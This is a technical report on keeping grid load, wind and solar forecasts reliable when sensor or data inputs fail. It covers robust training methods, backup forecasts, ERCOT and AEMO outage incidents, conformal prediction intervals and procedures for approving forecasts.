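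The standard practice of repeating the last reading worked best when each gap lasted 15 minutes, though the new method did nearly as well. For longer gaps, the new method was significantly better. A sensible system might therefore repeat the last reading for the first 15 minutes and then switch to the new method.

Stratigakos and Andrianesis tested their method against repeating old values, but not against estimates from the neighbouring farms. Since the second most important reading came from a neighbour, those estimates might have provided much of the same benefit. Stratigakos and Andrianesis cite a 2020 comparison by Tawn, Browell and Dinwoodie, in which retraining without the missing inputs beat several forms of imputation. That supports their general approach but doesn't show how large the advantage would be here. The simulated outages were also unrelated to the weather, but a storm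 can cut a data link just when wind output is changing fastest.

### SensorFault-Bench's comparison of training methods

The methods above mostly assume that the software knows which readings are missing. Windmann and colleagues compared seven methods that receive no such information, using the four datasets and eight simulated faults of SensorFault-Bench:

- **Adversarial training** changes each training input by a small amount in whatever direction raises the error most, and trains on the result.
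- **Randomised training** trains on inputs with random changes.
- **Fault augmentation** trains on simulated faults. These included gradual drift, clipped readings and bursts of lost data, but none of the eight faults used in the test.
- **An ensemble** combines the forecasts of several models.
- **Randomised smoothing** runs a finished model on several noisy copies of the input and averages the forecasts after discarding extremes.
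- **Adaptive robust loss** changes how strongly large errors influence training.
- **Reversible normalisation** (RevIN) rescales each channel by its average and standard deviation over the input history, then reverses the scaling in the forecast.

They applied each method to the same five trained models, except that they did not apply RevIN to PatchTST, which already contains a similar step. The table shows the average change in the worst-case degradation ratio, with negative numbers indicating improvement.

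| Method | Turbine | Transformer | Air quality | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | −0.059 | 0.000 | −0.136 | +0.023 |
| Randomised training | −0.036 | −0.004 | −0.146 | +0.011 |
| Fault augmentation | −0.019 | −0.001 | −0.039 | −0.025 |
| Ensemble | −0.023 | −0.005 | +0.007 | −0.019 |
| Randomised smoothing | −0.002 | 0.000 | +0.001 | −0.021 |
| Adaptive robust loss | +0.144 | +0.001 | −0.024 | −0.007 |
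| RevIN | +0.110 | +0.124 | +0.053 | +0.267 |

Adversarial and randomised training helped most on the turbine and air-quality data, where wrong values such as noise did the most damage. This makes sense because both methods train the model on slightly wrong values. One of the largest gains was on air quality, where adversarial training lowered the linear model DLinear's ratio from 1.63 to 1.29 with almost no change in its clean error. Randomised training, however, raised the average clean error on air quality by 0.026, mostly because one model, TSMixer, became much less accurate.

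On the traffic data, where missing and stuck readings mattered most, adversarial training raised the average ratio. But it reduced both the clean error and the error under the worst fault, so an operator might still prefer it. Fault augmentation lowered the traffic ratio in all three sets of training runs, but the average reduction was small and came mostly from PatchTST. On the turbine data, fault augmentation helped in some runs and hurt in others.

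RevIN is the clearest example of a method that performs well on clean data but poorly when a sensor fails. It lowered the average clean error by 0.045 on the transformer data and 0.063 on the traffic data. Rescaling each history probably helps when the level of a series changes between training and use, because the model only has to learn movements around the recent average.

A fault can corrupt that average. If a sensor reads 400 MW too high throughout the history, the average is also 400 MW too high. RevIN subtracts this average, so the model's input looks normal, and then adds it back to the forecast along with the error. If a sensor is stuck for most of the history, the standard deviation shrinks, and the restored forecast may vary too little. Windmann and colleagues found that RevIN raised the average ratios for drift and stuck sensors on all four datasets, which fits this explanation,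 though they did not isolate the cause.

The ratio is higher partly because the clean error is lower, which makes any later rise proportionally larger. But the average error under the worst fault also increased on every dataset and in all three sets of runs. On the turbine data, RevIN raised GRU's ratio from 1.06 to about 1.45. RevIN also raised GRU's ratio on the transformer data, but it was still worthwhile there because it lowered the clean error from 0.664 to 0.523 and the error under the worst fault from 0.707 to 0.667.

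No method was best in every case. The ensemble reduced errors most consistently, lowering the average clean error on all four datasets in all three sets of runs, but it has to run several models for each forecast. It usually changed the degradation ratio only slightly and sometimes made it worse.

Windmann and colleagues didn't include masks, estimates from neighbouring channels or learned groups of missing patterns in this comparison. Neither Stratigakos and Andrianesis nor Shabanpour and colleagues tested their methods on noise, drift or untagged frozen values. An operator who needs protection against both missing and wrong readings would have to combine methods from the two groups, and these studies don't show how well that works.

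## Switching to a backup forecast and widening the uncertainty

Training for missing inputs limits the error from a lost channel, but it doesn't help when the forecasting software stops or a provider sends nonsense. The operator then needs a *backup forecast*, a second forecast to use when the main one or its inputs fail. Because the backup is usually less accurate, the operator should report a wider uncertainty range for it.

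### A sequence of five backups

The order below is a reasonable default, but each operator needs to set its own time limits from tests on past data.

| Backup | What it still needs | How long it stays usable | Switch to it when | Leave it when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, fewer inputs | The model's software and the remaining channels | As long as its tested error with those inputs is acceptable | A check finds an input missing, late or wrong | The input has passed several checks in a row |
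| Second provider | That provider's data, software and hosting | As long as fresh forecasts arrive | The main forecast is late or implausible | The main forecast is fresh and matches recent demand |
| Last valid forecast | A stored copy and a correct clock | Usually hours, and never past its last forecast time | No provider has a fresh forecast | A new forecast passes its checks |
| Last measured value | Live measurements | Minutes on a steep ramp, longer on a quiet night | The stored forecast has run out or is clearly wrong | Any forecast passes its checks |
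| Manual forecast | Staff, past records and some view of present conditions | As long as staff can keep revising it | No automatic forecast is credible | An automatic forecast has matched demand for several intervals |

A model can run on fewer inputs for a long time if someone has measured its error without the missing ones. IsDown's *Outage in Solcast* (2025) reproduces status messages from Solcast, a solar forecasting company. For about 39 hours in March 2025, Solcast issued forecasts for the Americas "with reduced accuracy" because satellite data was arriving late. The warning was useful, but it gave no figure for the added error, so customers couldn't tell how much extra reserve to hold.

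An operator should judge a backup provider at the forecast horizon where it will be used. *Dud weather forecasts prove a headache for AEMO*, an undated RenewEconomy article, describes a comparison in which one of AEMO's weather providers was the best at 4, 24 and 72 hours ahead but the worst at one hour. That provider would have been a good backup for the day-ahead schedule but a poor one for the next hour.

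Combining the stored forecast with the latest reading often works better than using either alone. Suppose this morning's forecast gave 8,000 MW for now and 8,250 MW for five minutes from now, and the meters currently show 8,100 MW. Adding the forecast rise of 250 MW to the latest reading gives 8,350 MW. This keeps the shape of the morning ramp and corrects the starting level. The method needs a working meter, because correcting to a frozen reading makes the forecast worse.

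### How long the reserve lasts

A frozen demand figure becomes dangerous when its error exceeds the reserve. The time available for a response is

time left = reserve / rate of change − time to notice − time to switch

If demand rises by 50 MW a minute and 1,000 MW of reserve is available, the error from a frozen value equals the reserve after 20 minutes. If staff take eight minutes to notice and four to switch to the backup forecast, they have eight minutes to spare. An alarm that waits for six identical five-minute readings takes half an hour to go off, by which time the error is 1,500 MW. An age check that raises an alarm after two missed readings takes ten minutes.

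The limit should vary with the time of day. On a quiet night, with demand changing by 5 MW a minute, the same reserve lasts 200 minutes. The limit should also allow for other uses of the reserve. If the operator has to keep half of it for a power station failure, the rest lasts ten minutes instead of 20.

The same calculation shows why a stored forecast usually ranks ahead of a frozen reading as a backup. If the stored forecast predicts 45 of the 50 MW of growth each minute, the error grows by only 5 MW a minute and the reserve again lasts 200 minutes.

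Repeating the last measured value is much safer while the measurements keep updating. On the 50 MW ramp, each five-minute forecast is 250 MW too low, but the next reading resets the error, so it accumulates only when the readings stop.

### A blocked switch in Texas

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs a grid with more than 27 million customers. On the evening of 14 October 2025, its control room operators saw an abnormal spike in an external short-term load forecast and decided to switch to an internal one. A software bug stopped the switch from working properly, and the spike entered the calculation of how much generation to dispatch.

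In *Market Price Correction*, a submission to ERCOT's board, Drake (2025) reports high prices across the system from 8:10 to 8:15 pm and incorrect dispatch figures that affected prices until 9:15 pm. ERCOT identified the problem nine days later, on 23 October, and installed a fix on 28 October. By then its staff could no longer correct the prices on their own authority, because real-time prices become final at 4 pm on the second business day.

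ERCOT's *Potential Price Correction* (2025) told companies on 17 November that ERCOT would ask its board for permission to correct the prices. The correction would change the accounts of 18 companies by more than 2% and more than $20,000 each, and the largest change was about $140,000. Drake estimated that it would increase ERCOT's total payments to market participants by up to $812,753, or 3.8%. ERCOT's *Board-Approved Price Correction* (2025) records the board's approval on 9 December and the revised statements on 17 December, 64 days after the event. The correction could not change the dispatch instructions that power stations had already received.

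Detection worked that evening and an alternative forecast existed, but the switch to it failed. The nine-day gap suggests that nobody checked whether the change had taken effect. An automatic check could compare the load figure in the dispatch calculation with the internal forecast immediately after the switch and raise an alarm if they differ. A limit on how far the forecast can jump between runs would add protection that doesn't depend on the switch. ERCOT's account doesn't give the size of the spike, so we can't tell whether such a limit would have caught it.

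### Seventeen hours on measured output

AEMO's wind and solar forecasting systems, AWEFS and ASEFS, stopped producing dispatch forecasts on 11 March 2025. Corbet (2025), in *AWEFS and ASEFS dispatch availability forecast outage on 11 March, 2025*, found that the last forecast was for the 16:00 interval. The systems reportedly returned to normal at 09:40 the next morning, more than 17 hours later.

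For each affected farm, dispatch automatically replaced the forecast for the end of a five-minute interval with the output SCADA measured just before the interval. The affected farms had 3,668 MW of available output at the time of the change. Farms whose owners supplied their own forecasts appeared unaffected.

For solar, the direction of the resulting error is predictable, although Corbet's early review doesn't measure how much accuracy was lost. The last measured output is too high as a forecast late in the afternoon, when output is falling, and too low after sunrise, when it is rising. If 3,000 MW of solar falls steadily to zero over two and a half hours, each five-minute forecast is 100 MW too high. WattClarity saw the late-afternoon pattern at about 17:00 on 30 October 2025, when many more solar farms fell short of their targets than exceeded them. It tentatively attributed this to the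 common use of the last measured value in solar farms' forecasts.

Measured output can also understate what a wind farm could produce. Suppose dispatch has been holding a farm at 40 MW when the wind would allow 100 MW. The backup then forecasts 40 MW. Dispatch either keeps the cap and leaves the other 60 MW unused, or lifts the cap because the target now equals the forecast and receives 60 MW it did not plan for.

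The outage on the night of 11 March also left the farms that were still working normally without AEMO's forecasts as a backup. WattClarity reported that dispatch had returned to those forecasts in August 2025, when a provider's faulty zeros disrupted it. Corbet presumes that during the March outage, dispatch would have used measured output for any farm whose own forecast failed.

A similar outage followed on 10 November 2026. According to WattClarity's *Solar and wind forecasting systems experience 4 hour outage* (2026), farms without their own forecasts returned to using AEMO's at 22:25, four hours after the outage began. Most of that period was after sunset, when a solar farm's last measured output is an excellent forecast, so a four-hour outage starting at sunrise would have been a harder test.

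### Blank fields after a change of model

A successful switch between forecast models can still disrupt reports that use the forecasts. On 6 January 2025, ERCOT changed its selection of wind and solar forecast models because of possible extreme weather. ERCOT's *Notice of issue with reports containing hourly solar forecast* (2025) states that, for the affected hours, two hourly reports did not fill in the system-wide total or the flag showing which model was in use.

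The problem began with reports posted after 10 am on 6 January. According to ERCOT's *Identified issue resolved for reports containing hourly solar forecast* (2025), reports were complete again from 8:55 pm on 9 January, almost 83 hours later. ERCOT does not report any effect on dispatch, so this was a much smaller failure than the one in October.

It could still have mattered to a company whose own model used those reports. Software that turned a blank total into zero would have removed all wind or all solar from the forecast during extreme weather. The company could replace the missing total by adding up the regional forecasts, but it would also need to know which model ERCOT was using in each region, and the flag identifying that model was missing.

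### Shared causes and untested switches

A backup forecast provides little protection if the same fault stops both it and the main forecast. Suppose each is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down for 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If half of each forecast's downtime comes from a shared cause, both are down for about 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year.

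When a forecast and its backup fail together, the shared cause is often a computer service rather than a weather model. WindBorne Systems' *Forecast API down* (2026) records a four-hour incident in March 2026, which the weather company blamed on its hardware provider. A customer whose second forecast ran on the same hardware could have lost both. In September, PJM, which runs the grid in part of the eastern United States, warned that one brief outage could leave gaps in its published five-minute forecasts of wind, solar and load at the same time.

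Forecasts and measurements can also disappear together. *2 Hour Forecast Realtime API, 24 Hour Forecast Realtime API* (2026), a status notice from Singapore's government data platform, lists nine services that went down on 10 May 2026, including three weather forecasts and live readings of temperature, wind, humidity and rainfall. Some readings recovered and failed again, and the incident lasted more than 12 hours. A user who fetched everything from this platform would have lost both the new forecasts and the last measured value as backups, but could still have used a saved copy of the four-day outlook.

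AEMO's forecasting systems depend partly on SCADA, and AEMO (2020) warned wind and solar farms that bad or wrongly configured SCADA signals make its forecasts worse. When SCADA failed in January 2021 and the forecasting systems failed in March 2025, the backup worked because the other system was still running. A fault that stopped both would leave only the farms' own forecasts and manual estimates.

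Listing what each backup needs, down to the data link and the hosting company, will expose many of these overlaps. It won't expose a bug like the one in Texas, or the faults that stopped redundant SCADA systems from taking over. Those require a rehearsal on the live system, or on an exact copy, in which staff:

1. Switch to the backup during a quiet period.
2. Confirm that the number used in dispatch matches the backup's output.
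3. Check every report and program that reads the forecast.
4. Switch back and repeat the checks.

Planned maintenance is a convenient occasion to exercise a last-resort backup that otherwise goes unused. Before one piece of maintenance, ERCOT (2025) warned that its dispatch software might miss three intervals and that power stations might have to follow emergency instructions from the system that controls frequency.

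Switching back to the primary forecast needs as much care as switching to the backup. WindBorne's systems began to recover 17 minutes after the first notice, but the company warned that some forecasts might still be late. An operator who switched back as soon as the service responded could have received an old forecast. Operators should therefore check the forecast's age and accuracy, as well as the service's status, before switching back.

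### Intervals set from past errors

A *prediction interval* is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 90%. *Conformal prediction* sets the width of this range from a model's past errors. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, use a common version that holds back part of the data:

1. Train the model on one part of the past data.
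2. Run it on the other part, the *calibration set*, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Add this error to each new forecast for the top of the interval, and subtract it for the bottom.

With 99 past errors, the method uses the 90th smallest. If that error is 180 MW, a forecast of 8,000 MW gets an interval from 7,820 to 8,180 MW. The interval will contain the outcome at least 90% of the time and, if no two errors are equal, at most 91%. This holds for any model, though a bad model's intervals will be wide.

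The guarantee assumes that the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling the past and new cases would not change their statistics. Electricity demand isn't exchangeable, because summer differs from winter and rooftop solar keeps growing. An operator can reduce the problem by calibrating on recent, similar days, but still has to check how often the intervals contain actual demand.

Zaffran and colleagues proved that the guarantee still holds when missing values are imputed, whatever caused the gaps and for almost any reasonable imputation method. However, the calibration data must have the same kinds of gaps as the live data, and just as often. If someone has cleaned the archive before calibration, the calibration errors come from forecasts made with complete inputs, and the guarantee does not cover live forecasts with missing inputs.

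### Why correct average coverage can hide failure

The proof also concerns only the average over all forecasts. Suppose an interval contains actual demand in 92% of the hours when all inputs work, which are 95% of the year, and in 52% of the rest:

0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 90%

The average is exactly right, but demand falls outside the interval in about 210 of the 438 hours a year with missing inputs, when an operator would expect 44.

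The cause is an interval that stays too narrow when information disappears. For a linear model with normally distributed inputs and errors, Zaffran and colleagues give the correct width of a 90% interval as

width = 2 × 1.645 × √(βᵀΣβ + σ²)

Here β holds the weights on the missing inputs, Σ describes how uncertain those inputs remain given the working ones, and σ² is the variance of ordinary noise. Losing an input with a large weight widens the interval a lot unless the working inputs predict it well.

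The earlier two-sensor example shows the size of the effect. Its two inputs have weights of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. With added noise of standard deviation 0.2, and the best possible estimate of whatever is missing, the formula gives:

| Sensors working | Correct width | Coverage if the width stays at 0.66 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.66 | 90% |
| One | 1.19 | 64% |
| Neither | 3.19 | 27% |

AEMO's high-demand case has this weakness, because its margin is a percentage of the central forecast and doesn't grow when an input fails.

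### Recalibrating for the inputs that remain

The direct solution is to calibrate separately for each pattern of missing inputs. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this unrealistic in *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data*, because there are many possible patterns and few past cases match any one of them.

Zaffran and colleagues avoid the shortage of matching cases by creating them. If the temperature for Townsville is missing now, their method hides it throughout the calibration set, reruns the model on those past hours and sets the interval from the resulting errors. This amounts to a fault-injection test, which an operator can run in advance for the most likely failures, such as the loss of each data link.

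One version, *exact masking*, keeps only past cases with no gaps beyond the present ones, so every case has the same gaps after masking. The other, *nested masking*, keeps all the cases, including those with extra gaps, and usually produces wider intervals.

Exact masking can leave too few past cases to set an interval. If each of 24 inputs were missing 20% of the time, independently, and only one were missing now, about six of 1,000 past cases would qualify. A 90% interval needs at least nine, because with fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of past errors. Grid archives are usually much more complete than in this example, so exact masking should be practical for most operators.

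In tests with ten simulated inputs, the ordinary method's intervals barely widened as more inputs went missing, even though the model received a mask. Its coverage was right on average but fell well below 90% for the worst patterns of missing inputs. Exact masking brought coverage to about 90% for both the best and worst patterns. On three real datasets (bike hire, concrete strength and a biology dataset), the ordinary method again fell far short of the target for its worst pattern, while both new versions reached it.

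Their proof requires data to go missing purely by chance. Storms can break this assumption by cutting data links. An interval calibrated by hiding the same channel on calm days would then be too narrow. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) reweights the calibration errors to cover other causes of missing data, and reports much narrower intervals than standard methods with the same guarantee. The weights are estimates, so the result depends on their quality.

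In *Beyond Imputation*, Fan, Vo and colleagues (2026) instead let the width of the uncertainty range depend on which inputs are missing and on the output of a set of decision trees that can handle missing values directly. Their strictest guarantees cover the loss of any one named input and any pattern of missing inputs present in the calibration data. For patterns absent from that data, the guarantee is only approximate.

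A simpler design, which filled the gaps and supplied a mask showing which values were missing, had coverage of 85% to 89% on three simulated datasets and one of hospital stays, against a target of 90%. On the simulated data where the inputs' behaviour changed most with the pattern of missing values, its coverage was 84.8%, compared with 91.5% for the tree-based method. The tree-based method still had low coverage for rare patterns. On the hospital data, the patterns with coverage below 85% had appeared in the calibration set fewer than twice on average.

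None of these tests used electricity demand, so the exact percentages won't carry over to load forecasts. Giving a model a mask of the missing values did not by itself make its intervals wide enough, and that probably holds for load forecasts too. All these methods also need an accurate mask, as do models trained with input dropout.

Widening the interval alone is a poor remedy for a forecast with a known bias. If a demand figure froze 12 minutes ago while demand was rising by 50 MW a minute, actual demand is probably about 600 MW higher. An interval centred on the frozen value would have to be more than 1,200 MW wide to reach it, and half of that would cover a fall in demand that nobody expects. It is better to correct the centre first and then widen the interval for the remaining uncertainty.

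### Do missing inputs enter ERCOT's risk estimate?

An operator needs to combine the uncertainty in load, wind and solar, because other power stations have to supply what is left. This remainder is the *net load*: demand minus wind and solar output. Khan (2025), in *Probabilistic Near-term Uncertainty & Risk Assessments*, describes how ERCOT estimates its range for each of the next 168 hours:

1. Take a central forecast μ and a standard deviation σ for load, wind and solar. The σ values come from the forecast vendors.
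2. Collect forecast errors from the past three years, within 30 days of the present date, and divide each by the σ of its day. The result, z, shows how large the error was for the uncertainty stated at the time.
3. Select 90 past days whose net load had a similar shape to the day in question.
4. Draw past errors from this pool at random and calculate μ + zσ for load, wind and solar.
5. Draw a level of unplanned power station outages from similar past conditions, and use it if it is higher than the known outages for that hour.
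6. Repeat many times to get a distribution of net load and of spare capacity.

Suppose the central forecasts are 70,000 MW of load, 15,000 MW of wind and 10,000 MW of solar, with standard deviations of 1,500, 2,000 and 1,000 MW. The central net load is 45,000 MW. One draw might have z values of +1 for load, −0.5 for wind and −1 for solar. Load is then 71,500 MW, wind 14,000 MW and solar 9,000 MW, so net load is 48,500 MW. With 50,000 MW of other capacity, 1,500 MW is left. If the draw also includes 2,000 MW of additional outages, the system is 500 MW short.

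Khan's account contains no separate term for missing or faulty data, though the estimate may reflect them indirectly. The past errors include days when inputs failed, unless someone removed them, but those days are mixed with many normal ones. A vendor might also report a larger σ when its own data are incomplete. Neither ensures that the estimate responds when ERCOT knows an input is currently missing.

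In the example, if the errors are independent and normal and there are no extra outages, the chance of a shortage is about 3%. If lost wind data doubles the standard deviation of the wind forecast error to 4,000 MW, the chance rises to about 13%. An estimate that still used 2,000 MW would understate the risk by a factor of about four.

ERCOT's model could add this in the same way it handles power station outages, where it combines known outages with a random draw from past ones. It could use a larger tested σ for any input that is missing now and draw further data losses for the hours ahead from the incident log. Khan's planned improvements include batteries, customers who respond to prices and better outage models, but not data failures.

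## Deciding whether a forecast is fit for use

An operator that has tested a forecast and arranged a backup still has to decide whether to use the forecast in dispatch. It should set the tests and pass marks before anyone sees the results, because a team that has seen them can usually find a pass mark that the forecast meets. The procedure below has seven steps.

| Step | Evidence that should satisfy a reviewer | Evidence that should not |
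|---|---|---|
| List the loss cases | Cases taken from the outage log and from a map of shared links, suppliers and software | Single channels removed at random |
| Set a limit for each case | A figure in MW, based on the reserve available at that forecast horizon | An average percentage error, or a degradation ratio alone |
| Replay faults | Inputs exactly as they arrived, including late and frozen ones, plus simulated cases that the log lacks | Results from a cleaned archive |
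| Run beside the existing forecast | Forecasts issued live through the peak season, with every missed deadline counted | Forecasts produced afterwards from stored data |
| Test the backup switch | A live switch, with the number used in dispatch checked against the backup | A diagram, or a test of the backup model alone |
| Approve updates in stages | A first stage small enough for the reserve to cover, and a rehearsed way back | A vendor's assurance that the change is minor |
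| Monitor and retest | Alarms on large misses, and every loss case rerun on each retrained model | An average error that hasn't changed |

### Choosing the loss cases

Suppose a load forecast uses twenty weather stations, and each one reports 99% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all twenty are reporting at a given moment is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

At least one station is missing 18% of the time, or about 66 days a year. This is an ordinary operating condition, so the forecast should meet its normal accuracy target with any one station missing. If a vendor quotes accuracy only for complete data, the figure does not cover those days.

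The assumption of independence is the weak part of this calculation, because stations share data links, suppliers and databases. Suppose instead that ten stations report over one link and ten over another. Each link is down 0.5% of the time, and each station has faults of its own for another 0.5%. Every station still reports 99% of the time, but the losses fall very differently:

| Stations missing | Hours a year, independent failures | Hours a year, two shared links |
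|---|---|---|
| None | 7,165 | 7,845 |
| One | 1,447 | 788 |
| Two | 139 | 38 |
| Three to nine | 9 | 1 |
| Ten or more | Practically 0 | 87 |

When stations share links, the data is complete more often because much of their downtime overlaps. But the forecast also loses at least half its stations for 87 hours a year, which would almost never happen if the stations failed independently.

An outage log can show which column is closer to the truth. Two stations that fail independently should be missing at the same time for less than an hour a year. If the log shows 20 hours, they probably share a cause of failure, even if the network diagram doesn't show it. The people who maintain the communications should help write the list, since a forecasting team may not know that two stations depend on the same cabinet.

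The list need not be long. Twenty single stations, two links, two weather providers and a total loss of data make 25 cases. Testing each one as missing, frozen and zero takes 75 runs. Each run should include the time of day when values change fastest, because a frozen value causes the most error then. A reviewer shouldn't accept rarity alone as a reason to leave out a data loss that could cause a forecast error larger than the reserve.

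### Setting limits in megawatts

North American grid operators usually judge load forecasts by their average percentage error. S&P Global (2023) reported that some forecasts missed by up to 9% during the winter storm of December 2022, against a usual target of no more than 3%. Alison Silverstein, a consultant who had worked for the Texas and federal energy regulators, called average error "wholly inappropriate" for judging load forecasts because the misses matter rather than the mean.

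A low average error can hide a large error on a single day. If a forecast is wrong by 1.5% on 29 days and by 8% on the thirtieth, its average error is 1.7%, well within the target. In Texas, an 8% error on 22 December meant that demand peaked 5,883 MW above the previous day's forecast. The Midcontinent ISO, which runs a grid in the central part of the continent, happened to underestimate its peak the next day by the same amount. Its error was only 5.6% because its peak was larger, but both operators had to find another 5,883 MW.

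A percentage error also depends on what the operator divides by. PJM gave its error on 23 December as 8%, but the rounded figures reported with it were a forecast of 127,000 MW and a peak of roughly 140,500 MW. The difference between them is 9.6% of the peak or 10.6% of the forecast. An error limit in megawatts avoids this ambiguity.

A reasonable starting point for each horizon is

limit = reserve available in time − reserve needed for other events

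For a five-minute forecast, only fast reserves count. On the Australian mainland, AEMO typically requires 210 MW of generation that it can reduce continuously to correct small imbalances, and it raised this to 400 MW during the frequency disturbance of 19 August 2025, according to WattClarity. The faulty software update that day caused a surplus of about 1,550 MW, more than seven times the usual requirement. Other generators also respond automatically to frequency, so an error slightly above 210 MW would not cause a blackout. Still, any loss case that could produce an error above 210 MW needs another safeguard, and the reviewer should ask what it is.

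The error limit should be different for overestimates and underestimates. Travis Kavulla of NRG Energy, a power producer, told S&P Global that overestimating load may lead operators to schedule power stations that nobody needs, while underestimating it leads them to pass over stations that take a long time to start. A day-ahead forecast that is 1,000 MW too high mostly wastes money, but if it is too low by the same amount, it may be too late to start a station that turns out to be needed.

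The operator can then combine the limit with the frequency of each case. In this example, fault tests have produced the percentages in the third column for the system with two shared links:

| Stations missing | Hours a year | Chance that the error exceeds the limit | Expected hours over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,845 | 0.1% | 7.8 |
| One | 788 | 0.3% | 2.4 |
| Two to nine | 39 | 1% | 0.4 |
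| Ten or more | 87 | 20% | 17.4 |

The total is about 28 hours a year, and more than 60% of it comes from a condition that exists 1% of the time. If failures were independent, the same percentages would give only about 13 hours. In this case, another data link would probably reduce the risk more than a better model. The acceptable number of hours is a judgement about cost and safety, so the operator should record who made it and why.

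### Replaying faults and running in parallel

In a replay, the tester runs the model on the data the live system received during a past outage. The tester sends the stored messages in order of arrival through the same checks and gap-filling software, then compares the forecast with a separately kept record of what happened. Replays cover only faults that have already happened, so testers have to simulate the rest. They can also use a replay to check a simulation. If the forecast error is 150 MW in a simulation of a logged outage but 400 MW in the replay, the simulation has left something out, perhaps a link that kept reconnecting.

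The test set should also include extreme weather without faults, with the fault detectors switched on. On 23 December 2022, the temperature in parts of PJM's territory fell by 29 °F (16 °C) in 12 hours, breaking the 2014 record of 22 °F (12 °C). A detector with a limit based on the old record could have rejected accurate thermometer readings while demand was climbing. PJM said such conditions were new to its model, so the readings were more important than usual.

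The next step is to run the new forecast live without using it. ECMWF ran its learned model, AIFS, experimentally beside its physics-based one for more than a year before making it operational, which is long enough to include every season. Grid operators often allow less time. AEMO's *Semi-Scheduled Generation Dispatch Self-Forecast* (2023) describes how it decides whether a wind or solar farm's own five-minute forecast may replace AEMO's. AEMO collects the forecasts for at least eight weeks and then applies these tests:

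- At least 95% of the forecasts arrived ten seconds or more before the interval began.
- At least 60% of the intervals are usable for measuring accuracy.
- The average absolute error is no higher than that of AEMO's forecast.
- The RMSE, which gives more weight to large errors, is no higher either.

If the forecast fails the assessment, AEMO reassesses it each week on a longer record, up to 16 weeks. This is a good basic design because it compares live forecasts, made to a real deadline, with the forecast that dispatch would otherwise use.

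A reviewer can learn much less about failures from the eight-week evaluation. The 5% allowance for late or missing forecasts comes to about 67 hours, and intervals with no usable forecast are excluded from the accuracy score. A forecast that is unavailable in difficult weather could therefore score better than one that remains available but makes errors.

Bad measurements can also distort the score. If a farm's output reading is bad, AEMO's formula uses the farm's previous dispatch target as the "actual" output. When dispatch isn't limiting the farm's output, that target equals the forecast in use, which then scores an error of zero. This favours whichever forecast is in use, which is AEMO's during the trial and the owner's after approval.

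Eight weeks is also too short to count on a fault occurring naturally. If a data link fails at random four times a year, there is a 54% chance that it won't fail during the trial. A trial with no failures is statistically compatible with a rate of up to 19 a year. The procedure doesn't include a deliberate fault test, although AEMO expects owners to have tested their models beforehand. A reviewer should ask to see those tests.

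### Testing the switch and staging updates

A backup switch needs regular live tests, and North American rules offer a useful interval. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the continent's binding reliability standards. Its *Reliability Standard IRO-002-6* requires reliability coordinators, which oversee the grid across a wide area, to test the redundancy of their control-centre data exchange at least every 90 days. If a test fails, they must begin restoring the redundancy within two hours. National Law Review described a proposal to apply the same 90-day test to the companies that operate transmission lines and those that balance supply and demand, and to require data links that follow different routes.

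These tests cover the data connection, not the forecast. An operator could test the switchover to its backup forecast at the same 90-day interval. One successful test at installation isn't enough, because later software changes can break the switchover.

ERCOT's experience in December 2022 shows how an update can leave an operator with only a weaker backup. On 6 December, ERCOT began using an upgraded version of Itron's software, its main load-forecasting system. In the days before a storm later that month, it found that the new forecasts were too low because they counted the effect of holidays twice. ERCOT relied on other forecasts during the storm. Its backup system, from General Electric, could use only one weather provider, and an ERCOT forecaster said this led to larger errors than working Itron models would have produced.

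Itron denied that its software was at fault and said ERCOT hadn't had a chance to test the enhancements thoroughly. On either account, ERCOT changed its main forecast without testing it enough to rely on it, and 16 days later demand far exceeded the day-ahead forecast. It would be safer to finish major updates well before the peak season and keep the old version ready to run.

A quick return to the old version can limit the damage when a faulty update passes its tests. AEMO's *NEM dispatch engine constraint calculation error 10 August 2022* describes a software change to the dispatch engine that produced false requirements for frequency-control reserves in every region. Prices for those reserves rose to or near the market cap. AEMO reversed the change, and results were correct from the 12:40 interval. Before approving an update, an operator should rehearse reversing it, including any database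 change that the old version might not be able to read.

A provider can also use the reserve to decide how many plants to update at each stage. The August 2025 surplus averaged about 46 MW for each of the 34 plants. Four plants with that average surplus would have produced 182 MW, within the usual reserve of 210 MW, but five would have exceeded it. The provider could therefore update four plants, watch them for a full day, including sunrise and sunset, and then update the next group. Large plants would need stages of their own.

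### Monitoring after approval

After AEMO accepts an owner's forecast, it repeats the accuracy comparison every week, over the past one, four and eight weeks. The forecast stays in use if it passes over any one of the three periods. If all three have too few usable intervals, the forecast's status doesn't change.

This can easily miss a short, severe failure. Suppose a wind farm is producing 50 MW, and its forecast normally has an average absolute error of 2 MW and an RMSE of 3 MW. AEMO's forecast for the farm has errors of 2.2 and 3.5 MW. Then the farm's forecast falls to zero for half an hour:

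| Period | Average absolute error | RMSE | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 2.14 MW | 4.05 MW | Fail |
| Four weeks | 2.04 MW | 3.29 MW | Pass |
| Eight weeks | 2.02 MW | 3.15 MW | Pass |

The forecast stays in use. If the same thing happened to 34 farms at once, each could still pass, because the procedure assesses one farm at a time. A monitor should therefore also add up the errors of all farms that use the same provider and compare the total with the reserve.

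AEMO's control room watches for gross errors and can suppress a forecast immediately. The forecast can return at the next weekly assessment if it passes the same accuracy test, even if nobody has fixed the cause. Automatic checks on incoming forecasts have gaps too. According to ARENA's *Market participant self-forecasting technologies workshop*, a presentation from the trial that led to this scheme, AEMO chose a range check and a rolling error check but decided against a check for frozen values. The range check also accepts a forecast of zero.

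Some forecasts may also be inaccurate on purpose. WattClarity has described how owners can give up some accuracy for other goals, as long as they recover it in time to pass the weekly assessment. Recording the largest errors, with their times and causes, would make this harder to hide than reporting averages does.

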